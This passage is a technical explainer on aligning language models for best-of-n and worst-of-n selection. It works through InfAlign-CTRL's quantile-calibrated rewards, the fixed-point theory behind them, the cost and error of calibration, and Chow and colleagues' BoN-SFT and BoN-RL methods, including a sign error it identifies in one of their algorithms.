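With a single sample, turning a bad response into a median one is worth twice as much as turning a good one into an excellent one. With best-of-four, improving the good response is worth about 63 times as much as improving the bad one. With worst-of-four, improving the good response is worth almost nothing, because a response at quantile 0.8 is almost never the worst of four.

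The best-of-n reward is this steep partly because the objective is a win rate. In Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, the goal is the expected score of the selected response, and the corresponding derivative is

$$-\int_{r(y)}^{r_{\max}} n\,C(r)^{n-1}\,dr,$$

where $C(r)$ is the share of the policy's responses that score at most $r$. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, the first step for $n=4$ gives $u^4$ up to a constant. The move from 0.8 to 0.95 is then worth about 6.6 times as much as the move from 0.2 to 0.5. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is missing because the policy no longer has to beat a rival that also selects. This version also loses the independence from the model, because the integral depends on how the reward model spreads its raw scores.

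### How the transformations compare

The fixed-point transformation has no simple formula, so Balashankar and colleagues also tried a family that does:

$$\Phi_t(u) = \operatorname{sign}(t)\,e^{tu}.$$

A positive $t$ emphasizes the highest quantiles and a negative $t$ the lowest. With $t=10$, raising a response's quantile from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 74 times as much reward as raising it from 0.2 to 0.5, which is close to the ratio of 63 for $u^7$.

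They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence for each transformation by varying $\beta$ in the formulas, with $n=2$ and $n=4$. After selection, the fixed-point transformations give the best curves. For best-of-n, the identity $\Phi(u)=u$ and the logarithm, the two best choices for single samples, both do worse than the fixed point, and the logarithm is further behind. The exponential $e^{5u}$ is almost as good as the fixed point at $n=2$, as is $e^{10u}$ at $n=4$. For worst-of-n, the negative exponentials with $t=-5$ and $t=-10$ are similarly close to the fixed point, and the logarithm does better than the identity.

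The table shows the size of these differences at one point on the curves, calculated from the formulas. For each reward, we adjust $\beta$ so that the KL divergence is 0.131 nats, the value from the previous section.

| Training reward | Win rate, single sample | Win rate, best-of-four |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, $u$ | 64.6% | 67.6% |
| Logarithm, $\log u$ | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| First step of the iteration, $\frac{16}{7}u^7$ | 61.4% | 72.9% |
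| Exponential, $e^{10u}$ | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| Fixed point for $n=4$ | 60.7% | 73.0% |

With four samples, the gain over ordinary RLHF on the calibrated reward is 5.4 percentage points, but a user who draws only one sample loses 3.9 points. The top-tenth policy, at 70.9%, was already most of the way to the optimum. Almost all of the improvement comes from the first step of the iteration, so the exact shape of the reward matters little as long as it rises steeply near the top.

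Training with the reward $\frac{16}{7}u^7$ multiplies the probability of the very best responses by 4.2 and that of the very worst by 0.72, compared with 2.2 and 0.35 for the identity reward. The gain comes from raising the probability of the best responses more, while leaving most of the bad ones for selection to remove.

For worst-of-four at the same KL divergence, the identity gives a win rate of 70.7%, the logarithm 75.4%, $-e^{-10u}$ 76.6% and the first-step reward 76.9%. The logarithm does well because it falls without limit as $u$ approaches 0, which makes the policy's density zero at $u = 0$. The same property wastes KL divergence under best-of-n.

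The choice of transformation matters less when $\beta$ is very small. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* proves that all smooth, strictly increasing transformations with a finite value and a nonzero slope at $u=1$, such as the identity, $u^7$ and $e^{10u}$, lead to nearly the same policy as $\beta$ shrinks, once we rescale $\beta$ to match their slopes. This is because the policy concentrates close to $u=1$, where any such function is nearly linear.

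The example above is far from this limit. When the limiting policy's responses lie 0.03 below the top quantile on average, its KL divergence from the reference policy is already 2.5 nats, about 19 times the value in the table. The worst-of-n reward $-(1-u)^7$ is not in the group of rewards that share this limit, because its slope at $u=1$ is zero. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* assigns such functions to separate classes, each with its own limit.

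Two rewards with the same theoretical optimum can still produce different models in practice. In preliminary experiments in the same paper, the logarithm performed slightly worse than the identity. The paper attributes this to the path optimization takes when training stops short of the optimum.

### Is a fixed point the optimum?

Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition for optimality but not a sufficient one, so a policy that satisfies the coupled equations could be a local maximum that isn't global, or even a minimum. For best-of-n, any such policy is a global maximum because the objective is concave in the policy.

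To see why, suppose a coin flip before each sample decides which of two policies generates it. The mixture's distribution function is the average of the two policies' distribution functions. Since $F^n$ is convex in $F$, the mixture's integral in $1 - n\int F^n u^{n-1}\,du$ is at most the average of the two policies' integrals, so its win rate is at least the average of their win rates. Takakura and colleagues prove the corresponding result for expected reward, and for any procedure that weights a response by an increasing function of its quantile. The KL penalty is strictly convex, so subtracting it leaves an objective with one maximum, and any solution of the coupled equations must be that maximum.

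For worst-of-n, the win rate contains $(1-F)^n$ with a positive sign, so it is convex in the policy, and mixing two policies lowers it below their average. Suppose one policy always refuses a harmful request and another refuses 60% of the time. If a user tries four times, the policies refuse every attempt with probability 100% and 13%, an average of 56%. A mixture that picks between them by coin flip on each attempt refuses 80% of the time, so it refuses all four attempts with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%. Mixing helps for best-of-four. If two policies solve a problem 0% and 40% of the time, they succeed 0% and 87% of the time after selection, an average of 44%, while their mixture succeeds 59% of the time.

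Subtracting the KL penalty from a convex win rate can leave several local maxima. A safe-or-unsafe reward is enough to show this. Let the reference policy refuse 10% of the time and set $\beta=0.2$. If the trained policy refuses with probability $q$, the worst-of-four win rate is $\frac12(1+q^4-0.1^4)$. The derivative gives a refusal a reward of $2q^3$ and compliance a reward of 0, so the coupled equations become

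$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} + \frac{2q^3}{0.2}.$$

This equation has three solutions. At $q\approx 0.101$ the policy is close to the reference policy, and the objective is 0.500 for both to three decimals. At $q\approx 0.9996$ the win rate is 99.9%, the KL divergence is 2.30 nats and the objective is 0.540, which is the global maximum. The third solution, at about 0.66, is a local minimum. An iteration that starts from the reference policy converges to the first solution, because the computed reward there is tiny. When the model nearly always complies at least once in four attempts, refusing slightly more often barely raises the win rate. Starting the same iteration at $q=0.7$ leads to the global maximum.

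Concavity does not guarantee that the plain iteration converges, either. Suppose a reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the system uses best-of-four, and $\beta=0.1$. The derivative gives a correct answer a reward advantage of $2(1-p)^3$, where $p$ is the current success rate. This is 1.458 at the reference policy, so solving RLHF with that reward multiplies the odds of success by $e^{14.58}$ and pushes $p$ almost to 1. The advantage there is practically zero, so the next solution is the reference policy again. The iteration alternates between 10% and nearly 100% indefinitely, while the unique optimum is at about 52%.

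Takakura and colleagues fix this problem by adding a second KL penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. They prove that for best-of-n, the iteration then approaches the optimum exponentially fast. Their proof assumes the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely, but training changes the weights of a neural network, and the objective is generally not concave in those weights.

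No such proof is available for worst-of-n. Balashankar and colleagues found that their worst-of-n fixed point gave the best curve among the transformations they compared, but a policy outside that comparison could still be better.

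## How is InfAlign carried out, and how much did it gain?

The theory assumes we know each response's exact quantile among everything the reference policy might produce. Balashankar and colleagues estimate it from 100 sampled responses per prompt. Their training method, InfAlign-CTRL ("calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning"), applies an exponential transformation to the estimated quantile and uses the result as the reward in ordinary RLHF.

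### The algorithm on one prompt

InfAlign-CTRL has three steps:

1. Before training, sample $K$ responses $z_1,\dots,z_K$ from the reference policy for every training prompt, and score them with the reward model.
2. For each response $y$ that the policy produces during training, compute the share of these $K$ scores that it beats, with ties counting half. Call this estimated quantile $\hat u$. The reward is $e^{t\hat u}$ for best-of-n and $-e^{-t\hat u}$ for worst-of-n, with $t>0$.
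3. Update the policy on this reward, minus the usual KL penalty, using PPO (proximal policy optimization). This standard algorithm raises the probability of responses that earn more than a learned estimate of the average reward, and lowers the probability of the others, in small steps.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the reward model gives 100 reference responses scores between −2.1 and 3.4. During training, the policy produces four new responses, with scores of −1.6, 0.7, 2.3 and 2.9. The third scores higher than 90 of the reference responses and ties with two. Each tie counts as half, so its estimated quantile is 0.91.

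The table shows how far each response's reward lies above or below the average of the four, for three choices of reward with $t=10$. PPO would raise or lower each response's probability roughly in proportion to these numbers. The best-of-n column uses $e^{10(\hat u-1)}$, which is $e^{10\hat u}$ scaled to a maximum of 1. This scaling is equivalent to a change in $\beta$.

| Raw score | Estimated quantile | Identity | Best-of-n reward | Worst-of-n reward |
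|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 0.04 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | −0.09 | −0.28 | +0.16 |
| 2.3 | 0.91 | +0.30 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.17 |

The identity reward most strongly discourages the worst response, the best-of-n reward most strongly encourages the best one, and the worst-of-n reward is nearly the same for the top three.

Calibration also changes how prompts compare with one another. A raw score of 2.3 is excellent here, but on an easier prompt, where most reference responses score above 2, it might be at the 10th percentile. To check how much this matters, Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 reference responses to each of 10 test prompts. On most prompts, the scores deviated significantly from the ranks, and the size of the deviation varied. In the preprint, the average gap between score and rank was 0.22. Taking the square root, square or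 cube of every score left the gap above 0.15, while using per-prompt quantiles reduced it to 0.02.

GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, already removes part of this variation. It subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. This puts prompts on a common scale, but one outlying score can still dominate a group, which cannot happen with ranks. GRPO can be used with a transformed reward, because standardizing preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between responses.

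### The cost of calibration

Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration takes about 29% of total training time. They trained for the equivalent of 80 epochs (passes through the data) and assumed that a backward pass through the network takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. If we count calibration as 100 forward passes per prompt, and each epoch as one forward and one backward pass, calibration's share is $100/(100+80\times 3)$, or 29%. Real running times may differ, since a model generates text one token at a time and PPO also has to generate responses.

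The reference scores depend only on the prompts, the reference policy and the reward model, so a developer can reuse them for every value of $\beta$, $t$ and $n$. By the same count, calibration would take about 4% of the computation in a sweep over nine values of $\beta$.

Fewer samples may be enough for some purposes. The preprint used a simpler calibration, which raised each prompt's scores to the power that gave the median reference response a value of 0.5. Estimating the median from seven samples improved the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, although 100 samples did better. Matching two quantiles instead of the median alone helped further, but matching ten added little.

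*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, which trains on quantile rewards by regression instead of PPO, used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Using more reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one or three reference responses worked nearly as well as more, because most of the training responses scored above most of the reference responses, and extra samples add little precision in that range.

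### How quantile errors affect the reward

For one prompt, Balashankar and colleagues bound the largest error over all possible responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_y |\hat u(y) - u(y)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}.$$

For $K=100$ and 95% confidence, the bound is $\sqrt{3.69/200}\approx 0.136$. Halving it requires four times as many samples. An error of 0.136 in $u$ changes $e^{10u}$ by a factor of $e^{1.36}$, or about 3.9.

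The error for any one response is usually much smaller. The number of reference responses it outscores follows a binomial distribution, so the standard error of its estimated quantile is $\sqrt{u(1-u)/K}$. This is 0.05 at the median and 0.01 at the 99th percentile.

| True quantile | Standard error, K = 100 | Factor by which this error changes $e^{10u}$ | Error as a share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
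| 0.50 | 0.050 | 1.65 | 0.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 1.49 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.022 | 1.24 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.10 | 9% |

The last column matters most for training, because the RLHF optimum depends on differences in reward divided by $\beta$. Although the quantile estimates are more precise near the top, the exponential is so steep there that the reward error peaks at around the 95th percentile. At the KL divergence used in the earlier examples, 0.131 nats, a typical error at that percentile changes the response's target probability by about 28%. With the identity reward, a typical error changes it by at most about 10%. These errors differ between prompts, so they should partly cancel in a network that learns from tens of thousands of prompts.

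Another problem is that every response that beats all 100 reference samples gets the same quantile, 1. A response at the true 99th percentile does this 37% of the time. As the policy improves, more of its responses reach this ceiling and get the same reward, even if some are better than others. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* acknowledges that quantiles become less informative once a model has moved far beyond its reference policy, and suggests updating the reference policy and training again.

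The ceiling is more of a problem for larger $n$. The first-step reward from the previous section is $u^{2n-1}$, which is $u^7$ for best-of-four and $u^{63}$ for best-of-32. With 100 reference samples and no ties, a response that beats them all has quantile 1, and one that loses to a single sample has quantile 0.99. That one loss lowers the reward by 7% for $n=4$ and by 47% for $n=32$.

### The experiments

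Balashankar and colleagues tested InfAlign-CTRL on three tasks. Two use Anthropic's dialogue data, in which people chat with an assistant and mark which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. The third is summarizing Reddit posts. The policy and the reward models were versions of PaLM-2 S, a Google language model. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the preferred responses to make the reference policy, and trained the reward model on the preference pairs (44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness).

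The InfAlign paper compares InfAlign-CTRL with IPO, PPO on the uncalibrated reward, and two best-of-n distillation methods, BOND and BoNBoN. It plots win rate over the reference policy against KL divergence for models trained with $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.09.

A larger model, PaLM-2 M, served as the judge. It agreed with human preferences on 77.7% of pairs for helpfulness, 77.0% for harmlessness and 76.4% for summarization, about as often as human raters agree with one another on these tasks.

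If these disagreements were random errors, they would shrink the measured gains. A judge that errs on 23% of comparisons, whichever policy is better, would reduce a true lead of 5.5 percentage points to about 3. Errors that the judge shares with the training reward inflate the measured gains, because the policy learns to exploit them and the judge then counts the results as improvements. Shared errors are likely here, since both models belong to the same family and, according to the preprint, were trained on the same preference data.

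With a single sample and the identity reward, InfAlign-CTRL had a better trade-off than the other methods on both dialogue tasks and did about as well as the best of them on summarization. For best-of-four and worst-of-four selection, Balashankar and colleagues switched to the exponential rewards. In their notation, $t=10$ did best for best-of-four and $t=-10$ for worst-of-four, as expected from the calculations on the quantile line.

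| Task | Selection | Single-sample trade-off with identity reward | Largest lead over the best other method after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-four | Better than other methods | 3 points |
| Summarization | Best-of-four | Level with the best | 8 points |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-four | Better than other methods | 5 points |

Balashankar and colleagues' published abstract reports these figures as "up to 3-8%". Each is the widest gap along a curve, so a developer who has to choose $\beta$ in advance should expect a smaller gain. Differences in tuning between methods could also account for much of a 3-point gain.

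It is also unclear whether the harmlessness experiment used the full quantiles, because the published description still refers to calibration by each prompt's median reward, the preprint's method.

The preprint compares best-of-n and worst-of-n rewards "as measured by the PaLM-2 M reward model", which suggests that the same model both picked the best of the four responses and judged which policy won. If so, the results don't include the mistakes that a separate, weaker selector would make in a deployed system.

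### Calibration or transformation?

InfAlign-CTRL differs from ordinary PPO in that it calibrates the reward and then applies an exponential to it. The single-sample results measure the effect of calibration alone, because they use the identity reward, which omits the exponential. In theory, this reward has the same optimum as IPO, so its advantage over IPO on the dialogue tasks must come from training that gets closer to that optimum. In the preprint, Balashankar and colleagues attribute this advantage to estimating win rates from many samples of the reference policy, whereas IPO relies on existing pairs of responses.

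The preprint also reports larger gains after selection, 8 to 12 points for helpfulness and 4 to 9 for harmlessness, but these are over PPO on raw scores, while the published gains are over the best competing method. The competing methods IPO, BOND and BoNBoN all aim at win rates or ranks in some form. For helpfulness, most of the improvement over ordinary PPO therefore probably comes from replacing raw scores with ranks, and at most about 3 points come from what else InfAlign adds. This division is rough because the preprint and the published version calibrated rewards differently.

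The summarization results are the best evidence that the transformation helps. On that task, calibration alone gave no advantage with a single sample, but the full method led by up to 8 points at best-of-four. Under the win-rate formulas, the lead of $e^{10u}$ over the identity reward at best-of-four peaks at about 7 points, at a KL divergence of roughly half a nat. Some of the 8 points therefore probably comes from something else, such as competing methods that stopped short of their own optimum or noise in the evaluation.

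The single-sample results suggest that trained policies differ less from one another than optimal ones do. The formulas predict that, on single samples at 0.131 nats, a policy trained with $e^{10u}$ scores about 4 points lower than one trained with the identity. In the preprint's single-sample tests, however, the different transformations performed similarly. This is good for users who get only one sample, but PPO may not have fully produced the shift towards top responses that the theory calls for. Plotting the trained policies' densities over quantiles would show whether it did.

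### More samples and other procedures

Balashankar and colleagues also varied the transformation for best-of-n with $n=2$, 4 and 32. In the preprint, the gains were larger at $n=32$ than at $n=2$ for both best-of-n helpfulness and worst-of-n harmlessness.

The theory predicts this for best-of-n. At a KL divergence of 0.131 nats, the identity reward's win rate levels off at 68.7% as $n$ grows. A policy that multiplies the probability of the top 3% of responses by about five has the same KL divergence and wins about 84% at best-of-32. This potential gain of 15 points is nearly three times the gain available at best-of-four. Achieving it requires a reward that reliably identifies the top 3%, and only about three of 100 reference samples fall in that range.

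InfAlign was also tested with a procedure called *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws responses until one reaches the reference policy's 85th percentile for that prompt, up to a limit of 32 draws. The reference policy needs 6.6 draws on average. On the helpfulness data, policies trained with exponential rewards again did better than the other methods. The number of draws varies by prompt, so the benefit does not depend on matching the training reward to one fixed $n$.

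### Replications and related work

No other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments by December 2026, so all the evidence for InfAlign-CTRL comes from one team, which tested one model family on short dialogues and summaries. This evidence doesn't show how the method performs on long reasoning or software tasks. The reward in those tasks is often pass or fail, in which case a within-prompt transformation can only rescale $\beta$.

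Later work on training for selection has mostly used other methods. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) compares its method with existing approaches that accept graded rewards, but it does not list InfAlign among its baselines, all of which train directly on the best of several samples. Takakura and colleagues use a version of GRPO that handles objectives such as the best-of-n reward without a transformation fixed in advance.

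The closest independent evidence covers only calibration. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* trained 225 models with each of four methods, starting from two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, its quantile method scored highest or tied for highest in all four comparisons after correction for response length, with margins of 0 to 2.8 points over the next-best method. On LeetCode programming problems, its solutions passed an average of 32.7% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of responses. These results show that quantile rewards work outside Google's models, but the tests did not use best-of-n, and the other methods differed in more than how they treated the reward.

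## How can a model be trained through the best-of-n step itself?

InfAlign leaves the training algorithm alone and changes the reward. Chow and colleagues keep the reward and change which response earns it. Their objective is the expected reward of the answer that best-of-n selects:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{BoN}}(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)].$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, for example 1 if the final answer to a math problem is correct and 0 otherwise. The selection step uses the verifier's score $r$. A developer has both during training but only $r$ after deployment. Training with both can teach the model to avoid wrong answers that the verifier tends to score highly.

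### A formula for the selected answer

Training follows the gradient of $J$ with respect to the model's weights, but choosing a maximum has no useful gradient, because a slight change in one score either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it abruptly.

Reinforcement learning has an exact way around this. If $y^*$ is the selected answer among samples $y_1,\dots,y_n$, then

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(x,y^*)\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\Bigr].$$

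This formula avoids differentiating through the selection, but its gradient estimates are noisy because it gives all $n$ samples the same credit for the result. Later methods get better estimates from the same samples. The formula also doesn't help with supervised training, which requires the probability that best-of-n returns a particular expert answer.

Chow and colleagues instead approximate the distribution of the selected answer by

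$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y\mid x) \approx \frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda Q_\pi(x,y)}}{Z_\pi(x)},$$

where $Q_\pi(x,y)$ is the share of the current policy's responses that score no higher than $y$, and $Z_\pi(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential policy from the earlier sections, built on the current policy instead of the reference policy. The approximation comes from Gui and colleagues.

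The constant $\lambda$ depends only on $n$. It makes the KL divergence from the current policy equal to that of best-of-n:

$$\frac{(\lambda-1)e^\lambda+1}{e^\lambda-1} - \log\frac{e^\lambda-1}{\lambda} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The published equation has misplaced exponents. This version follows from the KL formula for the exponential policy. Its solution is about 4.9 for $n=4$, 9.1 for $n=8$ and 33.0 for $n=32$.

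An exponentially reweighted policy approximates best-of-n very closely if no two responses share a score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an identity for the KL divergence between the two. When both are equally far from the original policy, the divergence is $\lambda$ times the difference between their win rates. For $n=8$, both are 1.2 nats from the original policy, and the win rates are 88.89% for best-of-n and 88.97% for the reweighted policy, so the divergence between them is only about 0.007 nats.

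### BoN-SFT: imitating an expert

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model produces an expert's answer, while BoN-SFT raises the probability that best-of-n returns that answer. Best-of-n returns it only if the model produces it and the other samples score lower.

In the proceedings version, Chow and colleagues give the gradient as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{expert}}[\nabla f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{BoN}}}[\nabla f(y)],$$

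$$\nabla f(y) = \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)<r(x,y')\}\bigr].$$

For the expert's answer, $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ raises the answer's probability, as in ordinary SFT, and the $\lambda$ term lowers the probability of any response that outscores it. Both effects are reversed for the model's own selected answer, so that answer becomes less likely and responses that outscore it become more likely.

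Chow and colleagues say these reversed effects limit overfitting and maintain response quality, but in theory the effects cancel each other. If there are no ties, $Q_\pi$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under any policy, so $Z_\pi$ is the constant $(e^\lambda-1)/\lambda$. The reversed terms are the gradient of $Z_\pi$, so they average to zero as long as the win rates are exact and the approximation holds. The remaining terms train the model to imitate the expert and discourage responses that outscore the expert.

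That pressure makes sense if the expert's answers are correct, because a wrong response that outscores a correct one is a verifier error. But the pressure also makes correct responses less likely if the verifier scores them higher than the expert's.

The revised preprint has a different formula for $\nabla f$, with a plus sign before $\lambda$ and the comparison reversed. It also replaces the hard comparison with a smooth function of the difference in scores. Apart from the smoothing, the two formulas agree, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses:

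$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Raising the probability of responses that lose to the expert therefore has the same average effect as lowering the probability of responses that beat the expert.

### BoN-RL: learning from the reward

BoN-RL needs no expert answers. The model generates $n$ responses, the verifier picks one, and training uses the true reward of that one. With $b(x)$ as the average reward of selected answers, Chow and colleagues derive the gradient

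$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{BoN}}}\Bigl[(R(x,y)-b(x))\Bigl(\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)<r(x,y')\}\bigr]\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The part with $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is an ordinary policy gradient applied to selected answers. It makes a selected answer more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if its reward is below average. The part with $\lambda$ has the opposite effect on responses that would have outscored the selected answer, making them less likely when the selected answer's reward is above average and more likely when it is below.

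Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem are correct and get a verifier score of 0.7. Another 40% are plainly wrong and score 0.2, and the remaining 20% are wrong but convincing and score 0.9. Best-of-four returns a correct answer if it draws no convincing errors and at least one correct answer. This happens with probability $0.8^4-0.4^4$, or 38.4%, so best-of-four does worse here than a single sample, which is correct 40% of the time.

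Turning one percentage point of plainly wrong answers into correct ones would raise best-of-four accuracy by 0.25 points, while turning one point of convincing wrong answers into plainly wrong ones would raise it by 1.8 points. Ordinary RL on the true reward does not reward the second change, because the answer is wrong either way.

Chow and colleagues test two versions of this method. BoN-RL-V selects with a learned verifier, and BoN-RL-S selects with the true reward.

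### Right-or-wrong answers

If the verifier is exact and answers are simply right or wrong, the gradient needs no approximation. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample *fails*. The objective is then pass@n, or $J=1-p^n$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J = n p^{n-1}\,\nabla(1-p).$$

The success probability $1-p$ is the sum of $\pi(y\mid x)$ over correct answers. Its gradient is $(1-p)\,S_+$, where $S_+$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's correct answers. Therefore

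$$\nabla J = n p^{n-1}(1-p)\,S_+.$$

Ordinary RL has the weight $1-p$ in place of $np^{n-1}(1-p)$. The table compares them for $n=8$.

| Failure probability | Ordinary RL, $1-p$ | Best-of-eight, $8p^7(1-p)$ | Ratio, $8p^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.383 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 7.5 |

The two hardest problems have 7% of the total weight in the ordinary column and 94% in the best-of-eight column. This is because a better sample changes the best-of-eight result only if the other seven all fail, which has probability $p^7$ if each sample fails with probability $p$. That almost never happens on a problem the model already solves 90% of the time.

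The weight rises with difficulty until the success rate drops to $1/n$, here 12.5%. It then falls, reaching zero for problems the model never solves, because they yield no correct answers to reinforce.

Chow and colleagues call the method based on this formula BoN-RLB(P), where B stands for binary and P for positive-only. It trains only on selected answers that are correct. Since these appear with probability $1-p^n$, each gets the weight $np^{n-1}(1-p)/(1-p^n)$. This weight keeps rising with difficulty, from 0 towards 1. With $n=8$ and a 99% failure rate, the weight is 0.97, but only 7.7% of selected answers are correct.

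BoN-RL-S uses the exponential approximation, which is inaccurate for right-or-wrong scores because they produce many ties. At a failure rate of 0.9, it gives a best-of-eight success rate of 22%, while the true rate is 57%. The gradient is much less affected, because training still draws its selected answers from real best-of-n. For $n=8$, the average gradient has weights of 0.025, 0.494 and 0.078 at failure rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, compared with exact values of 0.031, 0.383 and 0.075.

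### A sign error in the two-term version

A third binary method, BoN-RLB, also trains on selected answers that are wrong. In Lemma 3 of the paper, its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{BoN},\,R=1}[\nabla\log\pi]\;\frac{np^{n-1}}{1-p^n} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{BoN},\,R=0}[\nabla\log\pi]\;\frac{np}{1-p},$$

where each expectation counts only selected answers with the stated reward. Algorithm 3, which is supposed to follow this gradient, has a *minus* sign before the failure term.

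We can check which is right. Best-of-n selects a correct answer with probability $1-p^n$, so the success term equals $np^{n-1}S_+$. It selects a wrong one with probability $p^n$, so the failure term equals $p^n\cdot\frac{np}{1-p}\,S_-$, where $S_-$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over wrong answers. Since $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over all answers, $(1-p)S_+ + pS_- = 0$, and the failure term becomes $-np^nS_+$. With the plus sign, the total is

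$$np^{n-1}S_+ - np^nS_+ = np^{n-1}(1-p)\,S_+,$$

which is exactly the gradient of $1-p^n$. With the minus sign, the total is $np^{n-1}(1+p)\,S_+$. Lemma 3 is therefore correct and Algorithm 3 is not.

The proceedings version by Chow and colleagues has the same mismatch. The proof in its appendix ends with "$-(-1)$", which amounts to a plus sign, before the failure term. The November 2025 revision of the preprint still has the mismatch.

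| Failure probability, n = 8 | Weight on a selected success | Weight on a selected failure | Net weight on $S_+$, plus sign | Net weight on $S_+$, minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000008 | 0.89 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000009 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 72 | 0.383 | 7.3 |
| 0.99 | 96.5 | 792 | 0.075 | 14.8 |

With the minus sign, the average update on each problem still makes correct answers more likely, which could be why an implementation with this error would still work. But the minus sign multiplies the exact weight by $(1+p)/(1-p)$, which is 19 at a 90% failure rate and 199 at 99%. For problems with very low success rates, the result resembles maximizing the logarithm of the success rate instead of pass@n.

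The sign matters more for how Chow and colleagues explain their results. They argue that BoN-RLB moves probability away from wrong answers, first towards the model's existing successful strategies and then, if those fail, towards new ones. They call this "implicit exploration". With the correct sign, however, the failure term makes selected wrong answers more likely and offsets part of the success term, which is too large on its own. Their explanation fits Algorithm 3, but that algorithm doesn't follow the gradient of pass@n.

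The exact gradient suggests a simpler explanation. It nearly stops training on problems that the model usually solves, while ordinary RL keeps concentrating probability on the answers that already work. More of the model's capacity can then go to problems that it rarely solves. On any one problem, the gradient's average direction is the same as in ordinary RL, so it doesn't specially reward trying a new strategy.

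The large weights in the table also make BoN-RLB noisy. At a 99% failure rate, one selected failure gets a weight of 792, although the correct average is 0.075. For $n=32$, the weight is 3,168. Chow and colleagues keep the estimated failure probability between 0.01 and 0.99 so that the weights stay finite, and recommend the positive-only method as a more stable alternative.

### Results on mathematics and code

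Chow and colleagues experimented with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. For mathematics, they trained on 12,000 of the 12,500 problems in MATH and tested on the other 500. The learned verifier was a separate Gemma 2B model, trained on solutions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger Google model, to predict whether a solution was correct. For code, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested on HumanEval, a similar benchmark of 164 problems.

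| Gemma 2B test | Before training | After training | Method | n in training | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best-of-32 with learned verifier | 26.8% | 30.8% | BoN-RL-V | 32 | 20 of 500 |
| MATH, single sample | 22% | 26% | BoN-RL-V | 32 | about 20 of 500 |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% | BoN-RL-S | 32 | 35 of 500 |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% | BoN-RLB(P) | 8 | 9 of 164 |

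Ordinary RL with the true reward lowered HumanEval pass@16 to 59.8%, three problems below the untrained model, and slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH. The theory predicts this pattern, but the differences are small. With 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 30% is about 2 percentage points.

More surprisingly, performance on a single sample improved by about 4 points, as did performance after selection. In the earlier examples, a policy that was better after selection was worse on a single sample. Selection with the learned verifier adds about 5 points both before and after training. Chow and colleagues suggest that sampling many answers during training helps the model find better ones, which then improves its performance in every setting. If so, much of the best-of-32 gain comes from generally better training, not from a policy specially suited to selection.

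The methods also differ in how many responses they sample during training. Training ran for 2,500 steps with a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts prompts, as in the paper's algorithms, BoN-RL with $n=32$ generated 2.56 million responses, while ordinary RL with one response per prompt generated 80,000. A fairer comparison would give ordinary RL the same number of samples.

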